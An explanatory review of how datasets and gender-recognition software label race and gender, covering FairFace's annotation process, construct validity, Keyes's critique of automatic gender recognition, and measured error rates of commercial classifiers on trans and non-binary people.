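# How algorithmic systems classify race and gender, and the criticism of fixed, single-category labels

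## Race and gender as variables in a dataset

Software that sorts people usually stores race and gender as variables, as do the tests researchers run to see whether it treats people fairly. Each variable is a column in a table, and each row represents a person or a picture of a person. Each cell holds one value, the label, which someone has to choose from a fixed list called the taxonomy. For gender the list is "male" and "female", and for race it has between two and about nine entries.

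Two papers criticize how researchers treat gender and race as variables, and later critics build on both. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined research on automatic gender recognition (AGR), software that assigns a gender to a person from a photograph or video, and found that the field's idea of gender excludes transgender people. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of the individual and so overlooks the institutions that sort people by race and treat them unequally.

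Race and gender cannot simply be left out of datasets. Researchers cannot calculate a gender pay gap without knowing which workers are women. Dong and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that American women earned 85% of what men earned in 2024. Hanna and colleagues also want race measured where a system may work worse for some groups. The dispute is over how to measure race and gender and, for gender, whether software should do it at all.

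### One photograph in five steps

Several people handle a label before it contributes to a finding about fairness, as the well-known *FairFace* dataset shows. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) compiled its 108,501 photographs of faces, most of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, because earlier collections consisted largely of white faces. Researchers still rely on it. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), for instance, used its labels to audit vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. Suppose one of the photographs shows a person who has a Filipino mother and a Venezuelan father and is non-binary, meaning that their gender is not simply "man" or "woman".

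The people who build a dataset choose its categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with a list from the US Census Bureau, counted Latino as a race although many treat it as an ethnicity, and separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because these groups "look clearly distinct". They dropped the categories for Native Americans and for Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found very few faces from those groups. Their final list has seven races and two genders. The person in the photograph can be labeled Southeast Asian or Latino but not both, and the list has no entry for their gender.

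For FairFace, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose a race, gender and age group for each face. Nobody asked the people photographed. If at least two workers agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo treated their answer as "ground truth", the usual term for the answers used to score a machine learning model. If all three differed, three new workers labeled the face, and the researchers discarded the picture if they could not agree either. Finally, the researchers trained a model on these first labels and rechecked by hand the pictures where the model and label disagreed. This procedure removes some of the faces that fit the categories worst, which makes the categories look tidier than they are.

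In more recent work, a machine often assigns the labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the bias in image models comes from their training images. They had three vision-language models label samples of people cut out of web images, kept the cases where all three agreed (and, for the rare label "mixed", some where only two did), and trained a classifier on those. The classifier then labelled 199,931,986 people by perceived gender and race. Two human annotators checked 648 images. On race, they agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.654 against 0.638, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is substantially subjective. Even so, simple counts of how often each labelled gender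 appears alongside particular words predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two widely used image models.

In training, a program then adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so a network trained on FairFace learns to predict the labels the workers chose. Whether this amounts to recognising race or gender depends on how valid those labels are.

Researchers compare a model's errors by group, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their model on faces from Twitter, news media and protest photographs, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. They measured the gap in gender accuracy as the logarithm of the ratio of the best group's accuracy to the worst group's, so 0 means equal accuracy. Their model scored 0.055. A model trained on LFWA+, an older and mostly white collection, scored 0.359 because its accuracy fell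 to 43.2% for Black women. Measuring this improvement required race and gender labels.

Accuracy on race itself is harder to interpret. The FairFace model matched the workers' label for 92.8% of White faces, 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces and 24.7% of Latino faces. The low figures could reflect a weak classifier or categories that can't be judged from a face. Girrbach and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation, since their human annotators also disagreed a good deal over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. This casts some doubt on FairFace's premise that observers can judge Latino race from a face.

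The last step is reporting the results, which can look different depending on how people are grouped. Kärkkäinen and Joo write that their model's accuracy on gender differs by less than 1% between men and women and between White and non-White faces. Across finer groups, the same model's accuracy ranged from 87.3% for East Asian men to 99.1% for Middle Eastern men. Later users may also give a label a new meaning. *DISCO* (2025) needed skin tone, which FairFace does not record, so it used the label "Black" to stand for dark skin, while noting that it did not endorse the dataset's idea of race. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) wrote "black-annotated" instead of "Black" to remind readers that the labels came from outside observers.

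### Concepts and measurements

Social scientists call an abstract concept, such as race or gender, a construct. Turning it into something that people can record and count is called operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher might use income to measure it, which would underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with a low income.

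Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and that establishing it takes argument as well as statistics. They distinguish it from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result. If three workers all label a person "male", their labels are consistent but may still be wrong about the person's gender.

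Poor validity can do harm on a large scale. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe an American tool for predicting health risk that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how sick the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care costs less. Only 17.7% of the patients the tool picked out for extra help were Black; with the bias corrected, the share would have been 46.5%. That tool mismeasured sickness, but Keyes and Hanna and colleagues also question the validity of the gender and race columns, which fairness tests usually assume. In the formulas that Carey and Wu collect, race or gender is a single variable *S*, with 0 for people outside the marginalised group and 1 for people in it, and the formulas are the same however those values were assigned. One of the simplest rules is P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = 1), which requires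 that both groups receive the favourable decision, *Ŷ* = 1, equally often.

### What an observer can and cannot see

A column headed "gender" may refer to several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* notes that sex and gender mean much the same in everyday speech, but many feminist writers distinguish them. The table below uses Dong and Wang's terms.

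| Term | What it refers to | What it can help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Bodily characteristics such as genitalia, hormones and genes | Disparities in healthcare |
| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman or another gender | Discrimination against transgender people |
| Gender expression | The observable characteristics that a person exhibits | Patterns of behaviour |
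| Perceived gender | The gender that an observer attributes to a person in a given setting | Discrimination by people who act on what they see |

For most people these match, but they may not for transgender people, whose gender differs from the one expected of the sex they were assigned at birth. Keyes describes the traditional Western view that gender follows from sex and is therefore binary, unchangeable and visible in the body. Under that view, a single column would be enough for everything in the table.

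A photograph shows some of a person's gender expression, from which an observer can form a perception, but it doesn't show chromosomes or a person's sense of self. Perception also depends on the evidence available. In an example from Dong and Wang, a woman named Alex might be perceived as a man on paper and as a woman in person. Dong and Wang argue that a study of discrimination by online recruiters should measure the gender a recruiter would perceive, and that self-reported identity may be a less valid choice. For a study of wage differences, they favor self-reported identity over perceived gender.

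Race can similarly be self-classified or observed. Self-classified race is the race a person selects from the options on a form, and observed race is the race someone else attributes to them. Hanna and colleagues distinguish several further meanings of race, but FairFace's labels all record observed race. The person with Filipino and Venezuelan parents might tick two boxes on a form that allowed it, but the crowd workers could give only one answer.

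### What "socially constructed" means

Critics of these labels often say that race and gender are socially constructed. Haslanger (2018), in *The Sex/Gender Distinction and the Social Construction of Reality*, observes that people broadly accept this claim, though its meaning remains controversial and often unclear. Hanna and colleagues, who draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking, mean that history, social forces and political power shaped the categories, and that people would have drawn them differently under other circumstances. For example, the 1977 US federal standard listed Hispanics as one of five groups, alongside Black and White people, but the 1997 revision made them an ethnic group instead. Moss (2019), in *Translation Tutorial*, designed an exercise in which machine learning researchers decide what it means for their data that the census changes its racial labels, and the number of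 them, from one count to the next. Moss complained that the fairness field had no theory of race with which to answer this question.

Race can be constructed and still be real. Metcalf (2022), in *Philosophy and Race*, compares it with money, which people create and allow to exist, though a person without money is still poor. Calling race constructed is also consistent with bodies differing, and it does not imply that people can leave a category by deciding to. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) holds that race is constructed but insists on measuring it because disputes over fair treatment in the United States so often involve race.

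Others hold that some of these categories correspond to biological differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* describes an older concept of races as discrete groups, each with an inherited biological foundation that all its members and nobody else share, and that shows in skin, hair and bone. The widespread view now is that such races are not biologically real. Scholars still debate a weaker claim, that reproductive isolation produced groups without sharp boundaries that share clusters of genetic material as well as looks, and that these groups might count as races. The biological case is much stronger for sex, since chromosomes, hormones and anatomy are plainly biological, although Keyes points out that intersex people do not fit the usual criteria for either sex. "Woman" can also simply mean a human female, and on that usage much of the table above reduces to one row.

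Most of this dispute does not affect a face dataset. Groups without sharp boundaries would not justify seven exclusive categories, and Kärkkäinen and Joo did not base their categories on genetic evidence. But the dispute does affect what the labels measure. Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and hold that annotators can see it. A careful annotator measures race itself if they are right, but only observed race if race is a matter of history and treatment, in which case the report ought to say so. Biology matters more directly in medicine, where a system may need information about a patient's body. Even there, a general label may be unsuitable, and Hanna and colleagues cite geneticists who want ancestry kept separate from racial categories.

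### Two complaints

Criticism of the labels tends to take one of two forms, and writers do not always distinguish them. One is that the label is wrong for a particular person, as when a classifier calls a trans woman "male" or a crowd worker marks a Latino man as White. The natural remedies are better accuracy, a chance to correct the entry, or asking people instead of guessing. Dong and Wang go further, arguing that even a correct guess presumes that an outsider can decide someone's gender, and so takes away some of that person's authority over it.

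The other complaint is that the set of labels is wrong. If the only options are "male" and "female", a non-binary person cannot be labelled correctly, yet either label would count as ground truth if two workers picked it. One remedy is to add categories. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) adds "Other" for gender, and "Mixed-race" and "Other" for race. Another is to give up single categories. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) notes that social scientists commonly treat race as a percentage of a population, for example in studies of police shootings, whereas machine learning researchers often simplify such attributes for the convenience of the algorithm. A percentage describes a neighbourhood well enough, but it is less clear how it would apply to one face.

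Adding gender categories to a dataset can make the individual labels less accurate. Once "non-binary" is an option, an annotator who has only a photograph must decide whom it applies to, and non-binary people have no particular look. A longer list works much better on a form that people fill in for themselves than when a stranger or a classifier labels them from a picture.

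## How gender recognition research defines gender

People assigned the FairFace labels by looking at photographs. Automatic gender recognition software learns from labels like these and applies them to new faces. Engineers have worked on it since about 1990, and have proposed using it to count shoppers, choose advertisements, speed up searches of face databases and control who enters a changing room. How gender can be defined in such software depends on choices its developers make before releasing it.

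### From a photograph to a label

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, divide gender recognition into four steps. The software first finds the face in a picture and crops around it. It then resizes and aligns the face, adjusts brightness and contrast, and removes surroundings such as the neck. In the third step, it turns the face into features, which are numbers that describe it. A common method places landmarks on the face and measures their relative positions, while other methods describe skin texture or pixel brightness. Developers keep the features that best distinguish the genders. In the last step, a classifier gives the face a gender label. It has learned from labelled examples which features go with each label.

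The gender binary comes from the training labels, not from the steps that find and align a face. If every example is labeled "male" or "female", the third step keeps the features that separate those two groups, and the classifier can output only those two labels. Adding a third output for non-binary people would not help by itself, because the classifier would have no examples to learn it from.

Quaresmini and Zanotti note that researchers have not settled which facial features carry information about gender, and that hairstyle seems to matter a great deal even in systems that are supposed to analyse only the face. Because hairstyles follow fashion, a classifier that relies on them may do badly where fashions differ.

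Many systems report a confidence score along with the label, and a high score is easy to misread. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label, *f* for female and *m* for male, and converts the two into a probability:

P(female) = e^*f* / (e^*f* + e^*m*)

The formula converts two raw scores, *f* for female and *m* for male, into probabilities that add up to 100% for every face. Scores of *f* = 3 and *m* = 0 give a 95.3% probability of female. Scores of −7 and −10 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. The result therefore cannot show that neither label fits. At best, a probability of 95% means that about 95% of similar faces in the training data were labeled "female".

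Researchers have still cited such confidence scores as evidence that their data are sound. Keyes quotes a study of Twitter users by Messias and colleagues (2017), who reported an average confidence of 95.22% for gender and 85.97% for race. Keyes objects that these figures show only that the results are consistent with the software's model of gender. They do not measure validity or, strictly speaking, even reliability, because nobody measured the same person twice.

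### Three assumptions in 58 papers

Few AGR researchers say how they define gender, so Keyes looked for implicit definitions in their papers. Keyes searched the full archives of the seven pattern recognition journals and conferences with the highest H-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a venue's papers. The search found 58 papers, published from 1995 to 2017, that developed AGR or used it to test a more general technique. The journals *Pattern Recognition* and *Pattern Recognition Letters* published 33 of them.

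Keyes coded each paper for the three assumptions of the traditional view, labelled binary, immutable and physiological. A paper counted towards an assumption if it relied on it explicitly or implicitly. The numbers of papers in the table are calculated from the percentages Keyes gives.

| Assumption | Papers focused on gender (28) | Other papers (30) | All papers (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 92.9% (26) | 96.7% (29) | 94.8% (55) |
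| Immutable | 71.4% (20) | 73.3% (22) | 72.4% (42) |
| Physiological | 82.1% (23) | 40% (12) | 60.3% (35) |

The most obvious assumption in gender recognition research is that gender is binary. One paper defines gender classification as "the binary classification problem" of deciding whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Others describe their labels as male and female without mentioning that these categories might be incomplete.

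As an example of treating gender as immutable, Keyes cites researchers who were reviewing their algorithm's apparent mistakes. Of one picture labelled "female", they wrote, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" They did not mention the possibility that the person was trans. Keyes classed a paper as treating gender as physiological if it referred to physical traits as a way of telling genders apart, for instance by reporting that a neural network was especially sensitive to the mouth and the area around the eyes.

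Many papers were not given the second and third codes only because their authors did not discuss the matter. Keyes found no paper that accepted gender as something a person can change. Lack of discussion also explains much of the gap in the last row, since researchers testing a general face recognition technique have little reason to discuss what gender is. Other authors tied gender to grooming instead of anatomy, as in the remark that a person with a goatee and moustache is more likely to be male and less likely to wear lipstick.

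The figure for binary gender is more trustworthy than the other two. A dataset with two labels treats gender as binary whatever its makers believe, so it matters little if a paper doesn't discuss the assumption. The other two figures rest on passing remarks. In the comment about the wig, researchers judge gender by the body rather than the clothes, which is arguably closer to the physiological assumption, and they may have been right about the person. Keyes takes another paper to imply immutability because it lists gender with age and race as "biological traits", but that reading requires several steps of interpretation. The finding that a network relies on the mouth describes the network, and the researchers who reported it could hold almost any theory of gender.

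Keyes coded these passages alone and reports no check by a second reader, who might have coded some of them differently. Keyes also identified papers by reading abstracts, and so would have missed any that mentioned testing a method on gender only in the main text. The sample leaves out specialised venues, which attract fewer citations. Keyes acknowledges this omission but thinks other papers are unlikely to change the result, because these 58 were so uniform. However, uniformity in the most prestigious venues is weak evidence about the rest.

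*From language to algorithm* (Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira, 2024), a later study with a different sample, offers better support. The three researchers used library and Google Scholar searches to collect 50 papers on facial and gender recognition from 2010 to 2020, and two of the three coded each paper. Their search terms included "transgender" and "non-binary", which should have favoured papers that consider such people, but only seven of the 50 did. Those seven mostly treated being trans as a medical matter, and almost all called the process "gender transformation", a phrase the researchers had not seen in any other English-language discussion of trans issues. The usual term, "gender transition", appeared once.

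### Researchers who borrow the tool

Keyes also looked at 12 papers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, that used AGR as a research method without building it. All were from 2014 or later, and most used commercial software to study behaviour on social networks. None described the software's model of gender or noted any limit to it, though many discussed other limitations. None mentioned trans people. One paper described its race labels as "limited to Asian, Black, and White" but gave no such warning about "male or female".

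Another of these papers, An and Weber (2016), did compare the software's labels with what people said about themselves. An and Weber searched Twitter biographies for words such as "husband" and "mom". The software labelled 82% of the 2,433 users with a female word as female, and 86% of the 2,033 users with a male word as male. Keyes treats the remainder as cases where the software contradicted the user, though some of those profile pictures may have shown someone else, such as a child or a celebrity. Checking against self-description is the right kind of test, but the word lists allowed for only two genders, so the test could not identify users whom neither label fit.

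Twelve papers are a small sample, but they suggest how an assumption about gender can spread. The HCI researchers adopted a definition of gender from software whose makers had seldom stated one.

### Whether practice has changed

None of the more recent reviews applies Keyes's coding to newer AGR papers. The closest is Beretta's *Gender in Pixels*, which reviewed over 60 computer vision papers on gender bias and found that most such work still treats gender as binary. Other evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

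*Beyond the binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2024) reviews 107 papers on sex or gender from Interspeech, a conference on speech technology, published between 2013 and 2023. Twelve of them were about recognising gender from a voice. Of the 107 papers, 86% treated gender as binary and 73.8% did not define it. Definitions became more common in the last two or three years of the period. The share of papers that went beyond two categories began to rise in 2023, although most papers that year still treated gender as binary.

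Gender data can be binary even when no software infers it, because a form that asks people their gender may offer only two options. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search engines and recommender systems from 2017 to 2021. Of the 73 that contained a gender variable, 62 used two categories without acknowledging that there might be more. Yet 53 of the 73 used self-reported gender or datasets in which it was probably self-reported, and only seven inferred gender from sources such as names or photographs.

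The clearer change is that researchers admit the problem more openly. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from the previous ten years. Of the 151 that dealt with gender, 138 considered only two genders, but 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation. The usual explanation was that the available datasets had only binary labels. Acknowledging the limitation doesn't necessarily change the work, however. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) cites a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language processing, over 93% of which treated gender as binary. Only 7% contained a definition that included trans or non-binary people, and more than half of those did not use it in their analysis.

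*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023), from one of Keyes's seven venues, still used the labels "male" and "female", but described them as "binarized perceived gender expression", assigned by outside annotators. This is an improvement, because readers now know that the labels record an impression and that someone forced it into two categories. Non-binary people in the pictures still get one of the same two labels. The figures from Ghosh and Wilson may not reflect the wider field, since people who study bias are probably more alert to how gender is labelled than people who build classifiers.

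### From the definition to harm

Keyes argues that this way of defining gender will hurt trans people once AGR is in use. Software that treats gender as determined by the body will tend to misclassify people whose gender differs from the one expected of their body, and software that recognizes only two genders must misclassify everyone who has another. The second kind of error follows from the design alone, but the first is a prediction about error rates. A content analysis cannot test that prediction, and Keyes called for an audit to measure the errors. Later tests of commercial classifiers found lower accuracy for trans people.

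The consequences of those errors depend on how people use the software. Keyes's most serious example is access control. AGR researchers had proposed cameras that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet or changing room. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave a reason for such checks, warning that mistaking a man for a woman might let in someone with threatening intentions. Keyes argues that an operator who receives an alert might demand identification that a trans person has been unable to update, order the person out, or call the police. Calling the police is the most dangerous of these responses, especially for trans women of colour, because police have a record of violence against trans people.

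Researchers had proposed using gender recognition to control toilet access, and people already called the police on trans people for using toilets. But Keyes cites no building that had installed such a system. The deployments Keyes identified in 2018 were for customer analytics and shopping recommendations.

Keyes feared that AGR would be used to control access to women's spaces, and Quaresmini and Zanotti describe a case in which it was. Giggle, a social app for women only, used AGR to screen its users. The software correctly classified Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman, as a woman and let her in. Some months later a human reviewer looked at her picture, decided that she was a man and blocked her, and she sued.

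Pennisi's *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems* adds the case of an Uber driver who lost access to her account in 2018, when her face had changed during transition and no longer matched the photograph on file. The harm was serious, but the system was comparing two pictures of one person and did not assign a gender, so the case is evidence about face verification and adds little support to Keyes's argument about AGR.

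The second harm is misgendering, which means referring to someone as a gender they are not. Keyes imagines a trans man who approaches a billboard and sees it switch to an advertisement for dresses. Pinney and colleagues describe a similar system that was used in 300 KFC restaurants in Beijing. It suggested meals based on a customer's apparent gender, age and "beauty", so a customer could hardly tell which of these had determined the suggestion. According to the press release, a man in his early twenties might be offered a crispy chicken hamburger, and a woman in her fifties porridge and soybean milk.

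Studies that Keyes cites link misgendering by other people to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. It is less certain that misgendering by a machine has the same effect. Trans people whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed in 2018 expected it to be worse, partly because computers are seen as objective, but they were responding to the idea of such systems rather than to experience with one.

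The third harm Keyes describes is erasure, meaning that research and design proceed as though trans people did not exist. The evidence is strongest for this harm because part of it does not depend on predictions about future effects. A social media study that gets its gender data from a two-way classifier cannot report anything about non-binary users, and it will place some trans men and women in the wrong group. Keyes suggests that AGR also narrows how researchers think, and points out that every HCI paper in the sample that used it also treated gender as binary elsewhere. It is equally possible that researchers who already thought of gender as binary saw nothing wrong with the tool.

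### The objection from small numbers

Keyes anticipates the reply that trans people are a very small part of the population and that every algorithm makes mistakes. It is true that errors on a small group barely change overall accuracy. If one person in 100 is trans, and a classifier is wrong about 30% of trans people and 2% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 97.7%, compared with 98% on a test that includes no trans people.

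Keyes answers that the distribution of the errors is what matters. In the example, a trans person is 15 times as likely as anyone else to get the wrong label, but the overall error rate does not show this. Keyes calls it discrimination when errors fall disproportionately on one group. These errors also add to the burden on trans people, whom most other systems, from medical procedures to public toilets, already treat as outliers.

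A low error rate does not seem to justify using gender recognition for access control, because someone whom the software wrongly keeps out of a changing room gains nothing from its accuracy with 99 other people. A low error rate is a better defense when a researcher wants only a total. If a sample of 10,000 people includes 100 who are trans and the software mislabels 30 of them, those errors shift the estimated share of women by at most 0.3 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for a study of how often women appear in films, but the software would be useless for finding out how trans people fare.

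### A contradiction in terms?

Keyes mainly objects to AGR on principle, arguing that no system for "non-consensually defining someone's gender" can be trans-inclusive and that the very idea is "a contradiction in terms." Better training data might fix the errors, but it would not resolve this objection. Keyes grants that people have built AGR systems with trans people in the data and that, strictly speaking, they succeeded. But these systems still sort people into categories, and no list could hold every non-binary gender. They also still assume that gender is strongly connected to the body.

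Keyes argues that being trans means knowing one's own gender despite what others have assigned, so self-knowledge must take precedence over other people's judgments. Automatic gender recognition (AGR) assigns gender from outside, even when its label is correct. Keyes concludes that designers should not build or deploy it. The argument rests partly on a particular account of what being trans means, and Keyes, who is trans, warns in the same paper that trans people hold many different models of gender.

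The claim is hard to dispute as worded, because "non-consensually defining" already contains the conflict. It is less obvious that all AGR fits this description, since some of it is consensual. Dong and Wang mention trans people who run their own pictures through a classifier to see whether they pass (whether others would perceive them as their gender), though the developer still sets the boundary they are measured against. An estimate of perceived gender used only to produce a statistic also need not define anyone, which is one reason Dong and Wang defend some uses of it while still calling the prediction illegitimate. Keyes could fairly respond that labels are seldom limited to such uses. The HCI papers treated a guess based on a profile picture as the user's gender without further comment.

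In 2020, another group of researchers tried to make the technology more inclusive. They argued that benchmark datasets with too few LGBTQ people could hide poor performance, and they built an "inclusive" database, according to Biometric Update's *Research to improve facial biometrics based gender classification LGBTQ inclusivity criticized*. Their system was meant to recognise non-binary people. Keyes is quoted in VentureBeat's *Study describes facial recognition system designed to identify non binary people* (2020) as "at best skeptical that they ever spoke to trans people", and said the researchers alternated between treating gender as fixed and visible and treating it as flexible. That inconsistency is difficult to avoid because non-binary people have no common look for a classifier to learn.

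Quaresmini and Zanotti instead propose letting users decide their own label. Their system shows users its prediction and gives them five seconds to replace it with "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If they don't respond, the prediction stands. This at least partly answers Keyes's objection about self-knowledge, but it works only where the user is looking at a screen, which rules out billboards and studies of other people's profile pictures. Because the training images carry only binary labels, the system also starts with zero accuracy for non-binary people, who must correct it every time. Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves raise the question of why one would not simply ask people their gender. They would also bar AGR from deciding who receives a service or an advantage, which would rule out using it to control access to toilets or Giggle.

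## How gender classifiers treat transgender and non-binary people

Keyes predicted that gender recognition software would misclassify many trans people, but could not determine how many from a review of papers. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured the errors by testing commercial image analysis services on photographs of people who had stated their own gender.

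### Testing software against self-described gender

Scheuerman and colleagues asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts which words people use for their gender, and picked seven that were common as hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender (having no gender). They collected 350 public Instagram photos for each, 2,450 in all, and treated the hashtag as the correct label. In FairFace, by contrast, strangers labeled the photos. The researchers kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face that was at least three-quarters visible, so error rates in ordinary use are probably higher.

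Companies sell this kind of analysis as an online service: a developer sends in a picture and gets back a list of attributes. Scheuerman and colleagues examined ten such services, and every gender classifier they found had only two labels, usually "male" and "female". Clarifai, a start-up, called its attribute "gender appearance" and used the labels "masculine" and "feminine", which is closer to a claim about perceived gender. The researchers then tested the classifiers of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on the Instagram photos. The table gives the share of photos each classified correctly.

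| Hashtag | Average | IBM | Microsoft | Clarifai | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 98.6% | 100% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| #man | 97.6% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 77.4% | 90.6% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the services misclassified 29.5% of the trans men, about twelve times the 2.4% rate for the #man group. The error rate for trans women was about seven times that for the #woman group. With 350 photos per group, each service's figure for trans men has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so chance cannot explain gaps this large.

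Scheuerman and colleagues calculated the zeros in the last row instead of measuring them, because neither label can be right for a non-binary person.

Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the services did worse on trans men than on trans women because they had learned from a narrower range of men's faces than of women's, though the researchers could not inspect the training data. The counts behind their table suggest another factor, the threshold each company sets between "male" and "female". Leaving out the non-binary groups, 700 of the remaining 1,400 photos should have been labelled female. Amazon labelled 815 of them female and Clarifai 694. A service that leans towards "female" will do well on trans women and badly on trans men, as Amazon did. Yet of the 700 trans men and trans women, Amazon classified 533 correctly and Clarifai 537, so moving the threshold mostly shifts errors from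 one group to the other. The threshold can't explain all the differences between services, because IBM classified 580 correctly.

Hashtags are a better guide to gender than a stranger's opinion, but they are imperfect. The #man and #woman groups may include trans people who did not mention being trans, and some people who use #transwoman are non-binary, so "female" may be wrong for them too. People who tag a photo #transman have also chosen to be visible as trans. If trans men whom strangers always see as men tend to use #man instead, the 70.5% figure is too low for trans men in general.

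The study also did not test how people would label the same photos. Strangers would have made mistakes too, but their error rate is unknown, so it is unclear whether the software is worse than people or simply repeats their judgments. No one can rerun the test on newer software, because the researchers destroyed the photos to protect the people in them. The figures describe four products in 2019, and some vendors have since withdrawn gender labels.

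### Why overall accuracy looks fine

Errors on a small group barely change a classifier's overall accuracy, so a classifier that does worse on that group can still score higher overall. Suppose that 50 people in a population of 10,000 are non-binary. A two-label classifier that labels everyone else correctly scores 99.5%, though it is wrong about every non-binary person. A second classifier that recognised all 50 non-binary people but mislabelled 60 of the others would score 99.4%.

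Even this 0.5% error would not appear in the score on an ordinary benchmark. If annotators had to label all 10,000 people as male or female, the answer key would give the 50 non-binary people one of those labels, and a classifier that always agreed with the annotators would score 100%.

The measured accuracy of Amazon's classifier depended heavily on which groups were tested. It was right for 97.4% of the #woman and #man photos, but overall accuracy fell to 86.8% when the #transwoman and #transman photos were added, and to 49.6% when the three non-binary groups were added as well. None of these figures estimates accuracy in the general population, because Scheuerman and colleagues deliberately made all seven groups the same size. Reporting accuracy separately for each group, as the *Gender Shades* audit did for skin tone and gender, keeps the results from depending on the mix of groups, but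 it requires a record of who is trans or non-binary.

### What trans people said about being classified

A year before those measurements, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham reported in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* what trans people thought of the technology. They interviewed 13 people by phone. About half were non-binary, and three worked in technology. The interviewers described possible uses in marketing, security and robotics, choosing examples that were not obviously good or bad.

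All 13 participants had serious concerns about the idea, and none could think of a benefit to users. Seven expected a machine's mistake to hurt more than a person's, three expected it to hurt about as much, and three expected it to hurt less. One man in the first group said that software would seem to offer "a more precise mathematical analysis" of him than a passer-by could. Others pointed out that you can correct a person. A trans woman who worked in technology disagreed, saying she would just think, "this machine is stupid".

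Interviewees worried more about what other people would do with the results. They imagined face scanners at the doors of public toilets, cameras that singled out trans people for violence, and a government register that kept them out of public jobs. One worried that software would flag trans people as "catfishing", or luring others with a false identity. Another thought people could lose their jobs if they were outed. Some also expected trouble for women and men who are not trans but whom the software might misclassify because of how they look.

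Hamidi and colleagues interviewed thirteen people, most of whom they recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres. A sample this small, recruited this way, can show what trans people worry about but not how common each worry is.

The systems they would accept mostly asked people for information instead of recognising their gender. One suggested that a device "just ask" for a person's pronouns. Another said it could skip gender altogether. For example, a robot could learn her name and then offer her a coffee. She thought gender recognition might be acceptable one day but was too easy to misuse now. Three wanted people to be able to consent to a label and confirm it, and one of them stressed that this should happen before the label affected anyone.

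Hamidi and colleagues recommended that designers leave gender out of systems that don't need it. They wanted systems that do need it to tell people before recording their gender, let them decline, and let them describe their gender in their own words and change that description later. Unlike Keyes, they did not call for an end to gender recognition.

### Affirmation and description

The strongest personal reason for wanting such software is that a correct label can be affirming. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a trans woman who posted a smiling selfie and wrote that she was having a hard day because of dysphoria, meaning distress about one's gendered body or about how others treat it. The services labelled her picture "lady" and "girl". The researchers suggest that she might have welcomed this, but they were guessing from her caption and did not ask her.

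The same software can easily do the reverse. At the average rates in the table, it would misclassify about one trans woman in eight and three trans men in ten. A trans man in the sample who wrote of "severe dysphoria" was labeled female by every service. So was a genderqueer person who told readers in their caption, in capital letters, not to call them "girl" or "she". Someone who tries a classifier on their own picture can decide whether to take that risk, but other people are labeled without asking to be.

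Image descriptions for blind people are a harder case, because a sighted person viewing a photograph usually forms an impression of gender, and a description that omits it gives blind people less information. But describing someone as "a woman" presents a guess as a fact. Describing visible details such as a beard, long hair or a dress would convey much of the same information and let listeners draw their own conclusions.

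Scheuerman and colleagues want companies to drop gender classification and use labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" instead, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). They argue that a cosmetics advertiser would benefit more from knowing who wears make-up than from knowing people's gender. They concede that a varying list of features is harder for developers to work with than two values.

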